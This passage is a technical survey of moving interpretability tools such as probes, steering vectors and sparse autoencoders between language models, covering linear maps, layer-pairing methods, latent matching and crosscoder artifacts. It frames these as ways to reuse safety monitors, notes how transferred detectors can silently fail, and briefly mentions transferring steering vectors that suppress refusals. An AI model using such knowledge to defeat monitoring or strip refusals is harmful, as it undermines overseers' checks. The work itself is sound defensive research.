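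An orthogonal constraint is stricter because it allows *M* only to rotate and reflect the space, which preserves lengths and angles. Finding the best such matrix is called the Procrustes problem, and it has an exact solution. The engineer computes the cross-covariance of the two sets of activations, factors it as $USV^\top$ (the singular value decomposition), and keeps $UV^\top$, discarding the stretching in *S*. A Procrustes map has much less freedom to fit noise, but it can't describe a model that stretches some axes more than others. If the models have different widths, the map can preserve only as many dimensions as the narrower one has.

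Separately fitted forward and reverse maps don't undo each other, even between models of the same width, because each regression shrinks its predictions toward the average. In one dimension, the product of the two slopes equals the squared correlation. If the correlation is 0.7, an activation mapped from A to B and back returns at 49% of its original distance from the average.

Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, therefore train both maps together. Their loss adds the errors of the two round trips to the errors of the two maps:

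$$\lVert Mh_A+m-h_B\rVert^2+\lVert Rh_B+r-h_A\rVert^2+\alpha\,\lVert R(Mh_A+m)+r-h_A\rVert^2+\alpha\,\lVert M(Rh_B+r)+m-h_B\rVert^2$$

In this loss, $\alpha$ sets the weight of the invertibility penalty, and they settled on 1 after trying several values. They used 180,000 passages of web text and included every ordinary token, which is far more data than Sadeghi and Becker used.

Each map was tested by running the early layers of one model, applying the map to their activations, and feeding the result to the later layers of the other model, which produced the prediction. The table gives the cross-entropy of these predictions, where lower is better.

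| Models | Small alone | Large alone | Small into large | Large into small | Small to large and back | Large to small and back |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M and 160M | 3.60 | 3.14 | 3.99 | 4.21 | 3.62 | 3.29 |
| GPT-2 small and medium | 3.07 | 2.77 | 3.08 | 3.35 | 3.07 | 2.81 |
| Gemma 2 2B and 9B | 2.52 | 2.36 | 3.28 | 2.73 | 2.53 | 2.66 |

The one-way figures are more informative than the round trips, which look excellent but were rewarded directly in training. GPT-2 medium's later layers predict text from GPT-2 small's mapped activations about as well (3.08) as GPT-2 small's own later layers do (3.07), so that map loses almost nothing. The map from the 2B to the 9B Gemma loses a good deal, since the hybrid does much worse than either model alone. All three pairs are easy cases, because both models in a pair come from the same family and use the same tokenizer.

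### Choosing the layers

A map of this kind connects one layer of each model, so researchers must choose which layers to pair. Chen and colleagues fix a layer in the smaller model, compare it with every layer of the larger one using singular vector canonical correlation analysis (SVCCA), and choose the layer with the highest score. SVCCA reduces each layer's activations to their main directions of variation, finds the weighted sums of coordinates in one layer that correlate best with weighted sums in the other, and averages the correlations to give the score. For Gemma, this paired layer 20 of 26 with layer 33 of 42, at nearly the same relative depth, but for Pythia it paired layer 3 of 6 with the relatively shallower layer 4 of 12.

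Sadeghi and Becker used a layer about 44% of the way through each of their three models, without searching for the best one. Chen and colleagues leave open how much their results depend on the choice of layer.

### Why probes and steering vectors need different rules

A steering vector $\delta$ is a change to an activation. To find the matching change in model B, map the activation with and without $\delta$ and subtract:

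$$\big(M(h_A+\delta)+m\big)-\big(Mh_A+m\big)=M\delta$$

The offset cancels, so the steering vector goes through the forward matrix alone.

A probe works in the opposite direction. It has weights *w* and an offset *c*, and it gives an activation of model A the score $w\cdot h_A+c$. On model B only $h_B$ is available, so the engineer has to express $h_A$ through $h_B$, which is what the reverse map does:

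$$w\cdot(Rh_B+r)+c=(R^\top w)\cdot h_B+(w\cdot r+c)$$

The probe's new weights are therefore $R^\top w$, the old weights multiplied by the transpose of the reverse matrix, and its new offset is $w\cdot r+c$.

Suppose model B's activations are the same as model A's, except that the first coordinate is 10 times as large. An activation of (3, 2) in A is then (30, 2) in B. The forward matrix, from A to B, multiplies the first coordinate by 10, and the reverse matrix multiplies it by 0.1.

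- As a steering vector it becomes (10, 1). Adding 1 to the first coordinate in A corresponds to adding 10 in B.
- As a probe it becomes (0.1, 1). The score of the activation above was 3 + 2 = 5 in A, and it is still 0.1 × 30 + 2 = 5 in B.

The same direction has turned into two that are nearly perpendicular, with a cosine of 2/10.1, or about 0.2.

Mixing up the rules gives wrong results. In model A, the activation (3, 2) scores 5 and (1, 5) scores 6. In model B, these activations become (30, 2) and (10, 5). The correct probe, (0.1, 1), still gives 5 and 6, but using (10, 1) as the probe gives 302 and 105, which reverses the ranking. Likewise, steering with (0.1, 1) would push model B almost entirely along the second coordinate.

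The offset matters once a probe has an alarm threshold. If model B also adds 5 to the first coordinate, (3, 2) becomes (35, 2), and the probe (0.1, 1) gives 5.5 instead of 5. Adding the correct offset, −0.5, brings the score back to 5. A missing offset would not affect AUROC, because the ranking of the scores stays the same.

If the map between two models of equal width is orthogonal, the two rules are the same. The inverse of an orthogonal matrix is its transpose, so $R^\top$ equals *M*.

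### Testing the rules on three models

Sadeghi and Becker used both rules to move probes and steering vectors for truthfulness and sentiment between Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B, covering every pair of models in both directions. The table gives the share of the native tool's performance that the transferred tool kept, measured above chance for probes. Each range covers four combinations of model pair and concept.

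| Transfer | Probe, probe rule | Probe, steering rule | Steering, steering rule | Steering, probe rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Into Gemma | 0.86 to 0.91 | −0.10 to 0.17 | 0.44 to 0.72 | 0.21 to 0.32 |
| Out of Gemma | 0.89 to 0.91 | 0.83 to 0.87 | 0.62 to 0.81 | −0.13 to 0.07 |
| Between Llama and Qwen | 0.81 to 0.91 | 0.62 to 0.86 | 0.54 to 0.93 | 0.39 to 0.85 |

The correct rule did better than the wrong one in all twelve combinations for probes and all twelve for steering. Using the wrong rule sometimes did little harm between Llama and Qwen, but with Gemma it could ruin the tool. Gemma resembles the stretched model in the example. The average difference between its activations on texts with and without a concept lies largely along directions that have little to do with the concept, so this difference barely works as a probe even in Gemma, with AUROCs of 0.60 and 0.63. It still steers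 Gemma well, and when mapped with the steering rule, it also steers Llama and Qwen at 62–81% of the strength of their own vectors.

The Procrustes map did about as well as the correct probe rule in ten of the twelve combinations. The exceptions were the two sentiment probes moved into Gemma, which kept 0.57 and 0.76 instead of 0.86 and 0.91. One would expect a map that can't stretch to do worse in those cases. Sadeghi and Becker didn't try steering with the Procrustes map.

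These results support the algebra more firmly than they support any general figure for how much survives a transfer. The twelve combinations come from only three models, so they aren't independent. The probe figures also overstate how much survives, because AUROC can't rise above 1 and a strong probe can lose much of its separation before its AUROC falls noticeably. The transferred probes kept 65–79% of the standardised distance between the two classes, and by this measure they still kept more than the steering vectors in nine of the twelve combinations. For a third concept, questions that a model can't answer, probes kept 89–96% of their above-chance performance and steering vectors kept 30–79% of their effect.

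Part of the loss in steering may come from the maps, which fitted the concept texts poorly. A transferred vector's direction alone is also an unreliable guide to how well it will steer. The sentiment vectors moved from Llama and Qwen into Gemma had cosines of −0.17 and −0.02 with Gemma's own vector, but they steered at 72% and 70% of its strength.

### Moving a whole SAE

An SAE reads activations with its encoder and writes them with its decoder, so moving one requires both rules. Chen and colleagues start from a simple procedure. Map model B's activation into model A, run A's SAE on it, and map the reconstruction back into B. Because every step except the SAE's activation function $\sigma$ is affine, the maps can be multiplied into the weights once and for all. If the original SAE is

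$$f=\sigma(W_{enc}h_A+b_{enc}),\qquad \hat h_A=W_{dec}f+b_{dec}$$

then the SAE for model B has the weights

$$W'_{enc}=W_{enc}R,\qquad b'_{enc}=W_{enc}\,r+b_{enc},\qquad W'_{dec}=MW_{dec},\qquad b'_{dec}=Mb_{dec}+m$$

Each latent's encoder weights work like a probe, so the probe rule converts them, including the offset, and the steering rule converts each decoder direction. The latents keep their numbers, so any labels carry over too, but the algebra doesn't guarantee that a label is still accurate.

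The moved SAEs reconstruct activations much worse than the originals. The table shows Chen and colleagues' figures for unexplained variance, converted to FVE, and how much cross-entropy rises when the reconstruction replaces the real activation.

| SAE | FVE on small model | FVE after move to large model | Cross-entropy rise on small model | Cross-entropy rise on large model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
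| Pythia 70M to 160M | 0.83 | 0.48 | 0.36 | 2.16 |
| GPT-2 small to medium | 0.89 | 0.61 | 0.08 | 0.96 |
| Gemma 2 2B to 9B | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.50 | 0.85 |

For Gemma, the losses roughly add up. The round trip from 9B to 2B and back adds 0.30 without any SAE, the SAE adds 0.50 on its own model, and the two together add 0.85. For Pythia, the same sum would give about 0.5, but the actual rise is four times that, possibly because the invertibility penalty rewards the maps for preserving information in any form that survives the return trip. The maps may then put some of that information along directions the small model rarely uses, and an SAE trained on that model's real activations would discard it. The moved SAE also can't write along more independent directions than the small model has dimensions.

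Chen and colleagues propose using these SAEs only as a starting point for training a native SAE, which then needs less compute.

They also tested which latents transfer well from GPT-2 small to GPT-2 medium. For each latent, they estimated its contribution to the next-token prediction in both models and correlated the two. They then had another language model rewrite sentences five times, keeping the structure but changing the content. They classed latents that fired on every version as structural, such as one for the last comma in a list, and the rest as semantic. Structural latents transferred fairly reliably, while semantic ones tended to transfer either well or badly. Most concepts that a safety team cares about, such as deception, would be semantic, so a good average is weak evidence that any particular one transferred well.

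### Small and large models of one family

Chen and colleagues tested probe transfer on Pythia 70M and 160M, using eight datasets with yes-or-no labels. In the smaller model, they picked the *k* SAE latents whose average activation differed most between the two classes, with *k* between 1 and 50, and trained a probe on those latents. They then mapped the larger model's activations into the smaller model's space and applied the probe there. These probes failed only on code and language identification, and recovered after retraining. But retraining needs labelled activations from the new model, and collecting them is much of the work that transfer was meant to avoid. An ordinary linear probe trained on the smaller model's full activations also transferred well, with accuracy similar to that of a probe trained on the larger model.

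In the steering test, which was harder, Chen and colleagues tried to use a vector to make Gemma 2 answer English prompts in another language. For each of 20 European languages, they computed the average difference between activations on that language and on English from 100 pairs of sentences. They moved these vectors between the 2B and 9B models and counted how many answers to 163 prompts were in the intended language. Without steering, almost none were. The table shows the percentage of answers in the intended language for some of the languages.

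| Language | 2B, own vector | 2B, vector from 9B | 9B, own vector | 9B, vector from 2B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 81 | 79 | 85 | 83 |
| Spanish | 74 | 69 | 80 | 69 |
| French | 83 | 77 | 9 | 69 |
| Swedish | 69 | 48 | 79 | 31 |
| Greek | 85 | 48 | 87 | 4 |
| Czech | 42 | 2 | 55 | 0 |
| Hungarian | 72 | 6 | 2 | 1 |

Across all 20 languages, the transferred vectors averaged 29% on the 2B model, against 54% for the model's own vectors. On the 9B model, the transferred vectors averaged 22% and the model's own averaged 32%, but the 9B model's own vectors are a doubtful baseline. They reached at most 9% for nine languages with alphabetically consecutive codes, from French (fr) to Romanian (ro), while the vectors transferred from the 2B model worked well for four of those nine. This pattern was probably caused by a fault in the run rather than by the languages themselves.

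Transfer worked better for languages that were common in the web text used to fit the maps. This makes sense, because a map fitted mostly on English gets little information about how the two models represent Greek. The test also used some information from the receiving model, because Chen and colleagues moved only the direction, then ran text in the intended language through that model to decide how far to push.

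Transferring vectors for other instructions, such as how to format an answer, worked less well. Those vectors came from the last token of a chat prompt, just after special formatting tokens that hardly occur on the web and were not in the data used to fit the maps. Chen and colleagues suspect this was the cause, though some instructions also had only about ten example pairs. An engineer who wants to monitor a chat model should probably fit the map on chats.

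### Mapping many layers at once

A map between two fixed layers assumes that whatever the tool reads at one layer of the old model sits at a single layer of the new one. *Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps* (Sudakov, Bar-Shalom and colleagues, 2026) drops this assumption. Its method, MATCHA, takes the activations of all layers of the running model at the last token of a prompt and predicts those of all layers of the model the tool was built for. Earlier maps, such as those Oozeer and colleagues used to move safety interventions, typically connect one pair of layers.

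MATCHA stacks the running model's activations into a matrix *X* with one row per layer. It then works in three steps:

$$\alpha=\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{Q\,(XW_K)^\top}{\sqrt d}\right),\qquad Z=\alpha XW,\qquad \hat Y=Z+\mathrm{FF}(Z)$$

1. Each layer of the tool's model has a learned query, a row of *Q*, with *d* entries. MATCHA compares it with a key computed from each layer of the running model. The softmax turns the scores into weights that add up to 1.
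2. It averages the running model's layers with these weights. Layer 12 of the tool's model might draw 20% on layer 9, 50% on layer 10 and 30% on layer 11. The matrix *W* then converts the result to the other model's width.
3. A small feed-forward network, FF, adds a non-linear correction.

The weights depend on the prompt, so the layers can correspond differently for different texts. Because of this and the feed-forward network, the map isn't affine, so it can't be multiplied into a probe's weights in advance. MATCHA instead maps each activation into the tool's model and applies the probe there. For steering, it maps the activation across, applies the vector and maps the change back. This doesn't require running the tool's model, and each mapping takes about 0.06 milliseconds.

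Sudakov and colleagues trained MATCHA on about 1,000 instruction prompts for each of the 42 ordered pairs of seven chat models with one to eight billion parameters. They compared it with several other ways of pairing layers. Each cell in the table has two numbers. The first is the share of 300 test prompts for which the mapped activation was closer to that prompt's true activation than to any other prompt's. The second is the AUROC of a transferred probe that detects wrong answers to trivia questions.

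| Method | Equal depth | Deeper to shallower | Shallower to deeper |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATCHA | 0.833 / 0.683 | 0.847 / 0.658 | 0.808 / 0.693 |
| Same relative depth | 0.727 / 0.646 | 0.757 / 0.654 | 0.686 / 0.664 |
| Layers counted back from the output | 0.716 / 0.647 | 0.759 / 0.634 | not possible |
| Layers weighted by similarity (CKA) | 0.544 / 0.549 | 0.634 / 0.593 | 0.567 / 0.597 |
| Linear regression per layer (Command-V) | 0.541 / 0.589 | 0.617 / 0.605 | 0.627 / 0.601 |
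| Optimal transport (HOT) | 0.030 / 0.642 | 0.041 / 0.639 | 0.037 / 0.652 |

The fairest comparisons with MATCHA are the rows that pair layers by relative depth or by counting back from the output, because they use the same feature map and change only the pairing. Learned pairing is clearly better than these at identifying the right prompt, especially between model families. It helps probes less, and from deeper to shallower models the benefit is within the variation between training runs. A usable probe doesn't seem to require good retrieval, since optimal transport almost never found the right prompt but its probes did nearly as well as those paired by relative depth.

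Command-V, the only method in the table that fits a purely linear map, was at a disadvantage because it used only about 1,000 prompts, fewer than the 4,096 coordinates of Llama-3.1-8B. Chen and colleagues fitted their affine maps on tens of millions of tokens. Command-V's low scores are therefore weak evidence of what an affine map can do with enough text.

The learned weights mostly follow relative depth, but each layer draws on a band of neighbouring layers. When Sudakov and colleagues kept only the strongest layer in each band, performance dropped sharply. That test is somewhat unfair, because MATCHA had been trained to use the whole band. Versions trained from the start with weights that didn't depend on the prompt also did worse, which is better evidence that the correspondence between layers varies with the text. Sudakov and colleagues also transferred steering vectors that suppress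 refusals, and MATCHA beat the other ways of pairing layers by a wide margin on three sets of harmful requests.

### Pairing latents instead of mapping activations

If both models already have their own SAEs, there is a way to transfer labels without any map between activations. Latent matching runs the same text through both models and both SAEs and looks for latents that fire together. For latent *i* of the first SAE, with value $u_i$ on each token, and latent *j* of the second, with value $v_j$, it computes the Pearson correlation

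$$\rho_{ij}=\frac{\mathbb E\big[(u_i-\bar u_i)(v_j-\bar v_j)\big]}{\sigma_{u_i}\,\sigma_{v_j}}$$

and pairs latent *i* with the *j* that gives the highest value. The label of one latent can then serve for its partner. Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, used only models with the same tokenizer, so that they could compare the latents token by token.

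Every latent has a best partner by this rule, even if the correlation is poor, so researchers must decide which pairs to trust. Lan and colleagues removed pairs that fired most strongly on spaces, punctuation or padding, and pairs with no shared keyword among their five top tokens. They also removed cases in which several latents of one SAE had the same partner in the other. The remaining latents were arranged similarly in the two models. But the filters raised the similarity scores, so they apply only to the latents that pair well, not to the whole dictionaries.

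*Towards Universality* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2024) shows more clearly how many latents have a close partner. It compares Pythia-160M with a Mamba model of similar size, which has no attention layers and passes information along the text in a running state. Each layer had an SAE with 24,576 latents. A Pythia latent's best correlation with a Mamba latent averaged 0.74. Just over 30% of latents had a partner above 0.95, so a cut-off at that level would leave almost 70% unpaired.

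Most of the shortfall appears even between models with the same architecture. Wang and colleagues found an average of 0.76 between two Pythia models trained from different random seeds, and only 0.81 between two sets of SAEs trained on the same Pythia model. SAE training doesn't produce the same dictionary every time, so some latents have no close counterpart even when the underlying model is identical.

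Dictionaries can also divide the same concept differently. Suppose one SAE has a dog latent that fires with equal strength on 1% of tokens, and the other has two latents that each fire on a different half of those tokens. The dog latent's correlation with each of them is about 0.71, so neither passes a cut-off of 0.95, although together the two match the dog latent exactly.

Complex concepts are also harder to carry over because their matched latents correlate less strongly. Wang and colleagues found that pairs with correlations near 1 were mostly simple latents that fire on a single token, such as a particular word ending or punctuation mark. More abstract latents usually scored between 0.3 and 0.8. Two of them could share a theme but respond most strongly to different examples, which lowers the correlation. Latents with very low scores were mostly uninterpretable, so little is lost by discarding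 them. But a strict cut-off also discards many of the abstract latents, whose labels take the most effort to write.

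## When is a match between two models an artifact of the method?

Moving a tool to a new model makes sense only if something in that model matches what the tool detects in the old one. The method used to look for a match can produce a false match or miss a real one. An engineer who relies on a false match trusts a label that doesn't fit the new model. If the method misses a real match, the engineer relabels a familiar feature or wrongly concludes that the new model lacks it.

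### Models that agree because they have to

Under joint selection all models use the same latents on a token, so their codes fire together whether or not a latent means the same thing in each. This alone can produce a high correlation. Suppose joint selection picks a latent on a share *q* of tokens, and the latent is zero everywhere else. On the selected tokens its value has average μ and standard deviation *s* in both models, but the two models' values are completely unrelated. The correlation over all tokens is then

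$$\rho=\frac{(1-q)\mu^2}{(1-q)\mu^2+s^2}$$

With *q* = 0.01, μ = 2 and *s* = 1, this is 3.96/4.96, or 0.80, all of which comes from the latent turning on and off at the same moments in both models. Dropping the zeros would reduce the figure to 0 here, but it would also hide real disagreements, where a latent fires in one model but not in another, so Ognev and colleagues keep them.

A better check is to select latents using each model alone. For every latent, Ognev and colleagues took the 50 text positions where it was strongest in one model and counted how many were also among its 50 strongest in another. By chance, the count would be about 0. The table gives the median over latents, with the number of latents in brackets.

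| Method | Joint selection | Solo selection |
|---|---|---|
| SPARC | 34 (7,054) | 0 (28,982) |
| SharedSAE | 33.5 (19,211) | 31.5 (21,123) |
| USAE | not defined | 28 (13,065) |

SPARC looks marginally better than SharedSAE with joint selection, but its agreement seems to vanish with solo selection. The correlations between code values follow the same pattern, falling from 0.94 to 0.00 for SPARC and from 0.90 to 0.79 for SharedSAE when selection changes from joint to solo.

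SPARC's models pick many of the same latents when each selects alone. On an average token, all four agree on 49 of their 128 latents, compared with 59 under SharedSAE. Ognev and colleagues trace the median overlap of zero to how much of the dictionary each model uses. Gemma alone selects 7,719 different SPARC latents, and OLMo alone selects 31,097. Gemma's set is almost the same as the 7,599 latents that joint selection ever uses. The models agree on this core, with an overlap of 32 to 34 for every pair that includes Gemma. The other pairs also use many thousands of rarely active latents outside the core, where the overlap is zero. Those latents outnumber the core, so they determine the median. SPARC trains only with joint selection, so the latents outside the core presumably received little shared training across the models.

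So SPARC's problem doesn't show in the 34, and it looks worse than it is in the 0. When Ognev and colleagues compared only the 13,065 most-used latents of each method under solo selection, the overlap was 33 for SharedSAE, 28 for USAE and 19 for SPARC. SPARC was also at a disadvantage because its run made only 8 passes through the data, compared with 32 for USAE and 62 for SharedSAE. An engineer could still reuse labels from SPARC's core, but would first have to check that each latent belongs to that core.

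### Agreement that training rewards

In the smaller preliminary set-up, removing SharedSAE's cross-reconstruction loss reduced the median correlation between models from 0.874 to 0.698. It also reduced the overlap of top positions across all four models from 20 of 50 to 10 of 50.

Some of the reported agreement therefore comes from the loss, which is designed to make the latents agree. Agreement that holds on new text is useful whatever its cause, but a high score on a quantity that is in the training objective, or close to it, mainly shows that training succeeded. It is weak evidence that the models shared the feature beforehand, or that a label fits both. The remaining 0.698 is not a clean baseline either, because half of the training steps still made all the models select latents together.

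Ognev and colleagues acknowledge that training optimises two of their three criteria, the choice of latents and the size of their values. It doesn't directly optimise the third, whether a latent means the same thing in each model.

They also compared decoder directions, which involves no selection step. Each model's directions lie in a different space, so they compared the pattern of angles between directions within each model. If the latents for "dog" and "cat" point in similar directions in one model, they should do so in the other. For latents that all four models use, these patterns correlated at 0.31, compared with 0.00 after shuffling the pairs. The agreement is real but much weaker than a correlation of 0.79 between code values would suggest.

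### The same label with a different effect

To test whether latents had the same meaning across four models, Ognev and colleagues labelled each latent separately from each model's strongest examples, and compared the labels only afterwards. All four labels named the same concept for 88 of 90 latents. However, most of the latents came from a pool selected partly for high correlation between models. The result therefore shows that well-matched latents have matching labels, but not how often ordinary latents do. Only 15 of the 90 represented abstract topics or patterns of discourse, and the rest represented words, phrases or points of syntax.

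The correlations of about 0.9 between label scores in different models may also overstate how similar the latents are. Vague descriptions will probably score badly in every model and precise ones well, which raises the correlation even where the latents do different things.

Agreement is lower for measures of what a latent does. An input score measures how well a latent tracks a pattern in the text the model reads, and an output score measures how strongly it influences what the model writes. Across the six pairs of models, input scores correlated at 0.52 and output scores at 0.48, so a latent's score in one model accounts for only about a quarter of the variation in its score in the other (the square of the correlation).

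A more direct experiment added each of 280 latents to the running models, at four times its usual strong activation, and listed the 30 tokens whose probability scores rose most. The median overlap of these lists between two models was 0.19, compared with 0.00 for mismatched latents, so the shared effect is real but modest. The 0.19 is an underestimate because the comparison matches tokens by spelling. A latent for geological strata promoted words such as "sedimentary" in Gemma and their Chinese equivalents in Qwen3, which counted as no overlap. But latents for word fragments really did fail, promoting incoherent sets of tokens in every model.

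Steering gave similar results. Ognev and colleagues chose 12 labelled latents and added each one's direction while the models continued 16 prompts. A panel of language models then judged whether the labelled concept appeared. At the latent's normal strong level, the share of texts containing the concept rose by 16 to 22 percentage points. At twice that level, it rose by 30 to 42 points, but the writing became noticeably less coherent. Random latents added at the same strengths changed the share by at most 4 points.

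Latents for topics such as geological strata steered all four models, but latents that detect month names or the years in citations steered none of them. Such a latent may be portable as a detector but useless for changing behaviour, even in the model where it was first labelled. A safety team that plans to steer with a shared latent needs to test whether it steers each model.

### Shared features that look exclusive

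The opposite error makes two models look more different than they are. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) identifies two ways the original crosscoder's sparsity penalty causes this error: complete shrinkage and latent decoupling.

Complete shrinkage follows from charging for the length of decoder directions. Take a latent whose value is 1 whenever it fires. Let *e* be the length of its direction in one model that would give the best reconstruction, *u* the length that training settles on, and *p* the price per unit of length. Training then minimises

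$$(e-u)^2+p\,u$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives *u* = *e* − *p*/2. Lengths can't be negative, so if this is below zero, the best choice is *u* = 0.

Suppose *p* = 1 and the latent's proper length is 3 in the chat model and 0.4 in the base model. After training, the lengths are 2.5 and 0. The penalty has removed a sixth of the latent's contribution to the chat model and all of its contribution to the base model. A latent that helps to describe both models now looks exclusive to the chat model, and the missing 0.4 becomes part of the base model's reconstruction error. The penalty also removes any other contribution below *p*/2.

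In latent decoupling, both models have the feature but the crosscoder represents it with separate latents. Suppose a concept fires on 60 texts in both models, on 20 more in the base model only, and on another 20 in the chat model only, and that its value and decoder lengths are always 1. The crosscoder can represent this concept in two ways.

| Description | Penalty | Active latents, summed over texts |
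|---|---|---|
| One shared latent (60 texts) and two exclusive ones (20 texts each) | 60 × 2 + 20 + 20 = 160 | 100 |
| One chat-only latent (80 texts) and one base-only latent (80 texts) | 80 + 80 = 160 | 160 |

The two descriptions give the same reconstruction and the same penalty, so the loss doesn't favour the accurate one. Under the second description, the base model has the "chat-only" concept on 60 of the 80 texts where the latent fires. A label written for the chat-only latent has no counterpart in the base model, even though the base model represents the same concept through an unlabelled twin latent.

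### Testing for missing contributions

Minder and colleagues devised a test for both problems, which they call Latent Scaling. It takes a supposedly chat-only latent *j* and asks how much of its chat direction would help to explain some target *y* in each model:

$$\beta_j=\arg\min_\beta\sum_i\lVert\beta f_j(x_i)\,d^{chat}_j-y_i\rVert^2$$

This is a regression with one unknown, so it has an exact solution and needs no further training. The ratio of the base model's β to the chat model's β is near 0 for a truly chat-specific latent and near 1 for a shared one.

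- To detect shrinkage, *y* is what remains of the activation after subtracting the contributions of all the other latents. If the penalty has deleted the latent's base direction, its contribution is still there to be found.
- To detect decoupling, *y* is the model's reconstruction. A high ratio means that other latents are already supplying the same information to the base model.

In the shrinkage example, the chat β is 3/2.5 = 1.2 and the base β is 0.4/2.5 = 0.16. Their ratio, 0.13, matches the true proportion of 0.4 to 3. Minder and colleagues count a latent as chat-specific if this ratio is below 0.2 and the one for decoupling is below 0.5, so this latent would still pass. A latent with proper lengths of 1.5 in the chat model and 0.4 in the base model would also shrink to zero in the base model, but its ratio of 0.27 is above the cutoff, so it would not count as chat-specific. The test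 recovers the information lost to shrinkage, but the researcher still has to decide how much presence in the second model counts as sharing.

### What changed with a different sparsity rule

The remedy was to replace the penalty with BatchTopK. For a batch of *n* positions, it ranks all the latent values, each multiplied by the sum of the latent's decoder lengths, and keeps the largest *n* × *k*, so an average of *k* latents are active per position. BatchTopK doesn't penalize decoder length, so nothing pushes a small but useful direction to zero. It also limits the number of active latents, which favors the accurate description in the decoupling example because that description needs 100 activations instead of 160.

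Minder and colleagues trained both versions on the middle layer of Gemma 2 2B and its chat-tuned model, with 73,728 latents, about 100 of them active at a time. They classified the latents by decoder length alone, calling a latent chat-only if its decoder vector for the base model was at most a fifth as long as its decoder vector for the chat model.

| Type of latent | Original penalty | BatchTopK |
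|---|---|---|
| Base-only | 1,437 | 5 |
| Shared | 53,569 | 62,373 |
| Chat-only | 3,176 | 134 |

The number of chat-only latents fell by 96%, from 3,176 to 134. Most of the 3,176 failed the Latent Scaling test, while most of the 134 passed. This casts doubt on the neat clusters that Lindsey and colleagues found in Claude 3 Sonnet, because their crosscoder used the same kind of penalty. It may also help explain why most of the exclusive latents in their crosscoder had no obvious interpretation. In the Gemma crosscoder, the chat-only latents that shrinkage and decoupling affected most were also the hardest to interpret.

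Minder and colleagues also tested the 3,176 BatchTopK latents with the highest relative norms, and more of these passed than of the original crosscoder's 3,176. BatchTopK therefore didn't find fewer real differences, despite the fall to 134. Many of them must lie below the cut-off for "chat-only". Decoder length had become a useful way to rank latents, but the old cut-off was too strict.

An intervention supports the ranking. Researchers added the chat directions of selected latents to the base model's activations, fed the result into the chat model's later layers, and measured how close the predictions came to the real chat model's. Near the start of a response, the half of the BatchTopK latents with the higher relative norms closed 50% of the gap, and the other half closed 6%. With the original penalty, the lower-ranked half did slightly better than the higher-ranked half, so decoder length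 did not help identify which latents mattered.

The original crosscoder also gave direct evidence of decoupling, since 109 pairs of chat-only and base-only latents had nearly identical directions (cosine above 0.9). But about 60% of these pairs fired mostly on different texts, which suggests that the two models sometimes represent a concept in the same way but use it in different situations. A crosscoder can't separate these shared concepts from ones that fine-tuning created, a limitation that Minder and colleagues list as an open problem.

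They found the same pattern of errors in Llama 3.2 1B and Llama 3.1 8B, and in a crosscoder that another group had trained on the Gemma models. All of these compare a base model with its chat version, so the counts are weak evidence about models from different families. The mechanism should apply there too and is probably at least as troublesome, because separately trained models are more likely to represent a feature at very different strengths. BatchTopK has its own bias, towards shared latents.

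SharedSAE has no penalty on decoder lengths, but it can still produce false differences when the token sample is small. On a sample of 20,000 tokens, Ognev and colleagues found 1,397 latents that only one model selected on at least 0.1% of tokens. A latent at that threshold appears about 20 times in such a sample, so chance largely determines which models reach it. With 100,000 tokens, only 305 of these latents still appeared exclusive to one model, 497 were shared, and nearly all the rest fell below the threshold in every model.

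### How maps and matched latents go wrong

A post-hoc map has no latents to split or shrink, but its regression favors the directions that vary most, because it minimizes squared error over all the fitting text. Suppose a concept appears on one token in 10,000 and shifts the activation by 4 units. It contributes about 16 × 0.0001 = 0.0016 to the variance. An ordinary direction with a standard deviation of 1 contributes 1, which is 625 times as much. The map can therefore miss the rare concept completely and still have an excellent average fit.

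A map between two models may match a feature in one to the wrong feature in the other. If harmful requests in the fitting text occur only in forum posts, the map can connect the old model's "harmful request" direction to the new model's "forum post" direction with almost no increase in fitting error. The transferred probe will then do well on test data drawn from forums and fail on anything else. Testing the probe on text from the same source as the fitting data therefore can't rule out a false match.

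A non-linear map can compute a concept that the new model does not represent. Testing on unseen text shows whether a map has merely fitted noise, but it does not reveal this problem. For example, a model might represent "request for instructions" and "weapon" separately but have no feature for the two together. A map could multiply them and pass the result to a probe for dangerous requests. The detector would work, which may be all an engineer wants, but its success would not show that the new model has the old model's feature. A steering vector for that feature might have little effect.

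Researchers usually check for this problem in probes by training the same probe again on shuffled labels. If it still does well, its success comes from its own flexibility. *CHRONOLENS* (Bhatia, Schlenker and colleagues, 2026), a study of how five languages changed in parliamentary speech, applies this control to every probe it uses to interpret its crosscoder. The equivalent for a map between models is to fit it on shuffled pairs of texts and see how well a transferred tool still works.

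Latent matching depends on two separately trained dictionaries, and SAE training is unstable, as Paulo and Belrose report in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025). Ognev and colleagues ran a small check by training two SAEs on Qwen3 that differed only in the random seed. The two SAEs' FVEs were within 0.001 of each other, but the median latent's best match in the other dictionary had a correlation of only 0.77. Where two latents were each other's best match, the median was 0.87. This is a single pair of runs, but it agrees with the 0.81 that Wang and colleagues found for Pythia.

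Joint dictionaries avoid this instability only within a single run. The three SharedSAE runs with different seeds also agreed closely in FVE, but the Qwen3 result shows that such agreement implies little about individual latents. If a team retrains its joint dictionary from scratch, the old labels may no longer apply.

Matching by best correlation also inflates the scores somewhat, because it keeps the highest of thousands of correlations. Pairing raw activation coordinates the same way, without a dictionary, gave a median correlation of 0.14, so matched latents have to exceed 0.14, not just zero.

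### Controls

When each model selects latents on its own, the agreement forced by joint selection disappears. To see how much of the remaining agreement could be coincidence, Ognev and colleagues shuffled the latents a hundred times, swapping only latents that a model uses about equally often. The table compares SharedSAE's results with those from the shuffled latents. Its last row comes from the separate experiment on promoted tokens.

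| Measure | Same latent | Mismatched latents |
|---|---|---|
| Latents that all four models select on a token, of 128 | 59 | about 3 |
| Shared positions among the top 50, for a pair of models | 31.5 | 0 |
| Correlation of code values, solo selection | 0.79 | about 0 |
| Evenness of use across models, two measures with a maximum of 4 | 3.88 and 3.90 | 3.65 and 3.43 |
| Overlap of the 30 most promoted tokens | 0.19 | 0.00 |

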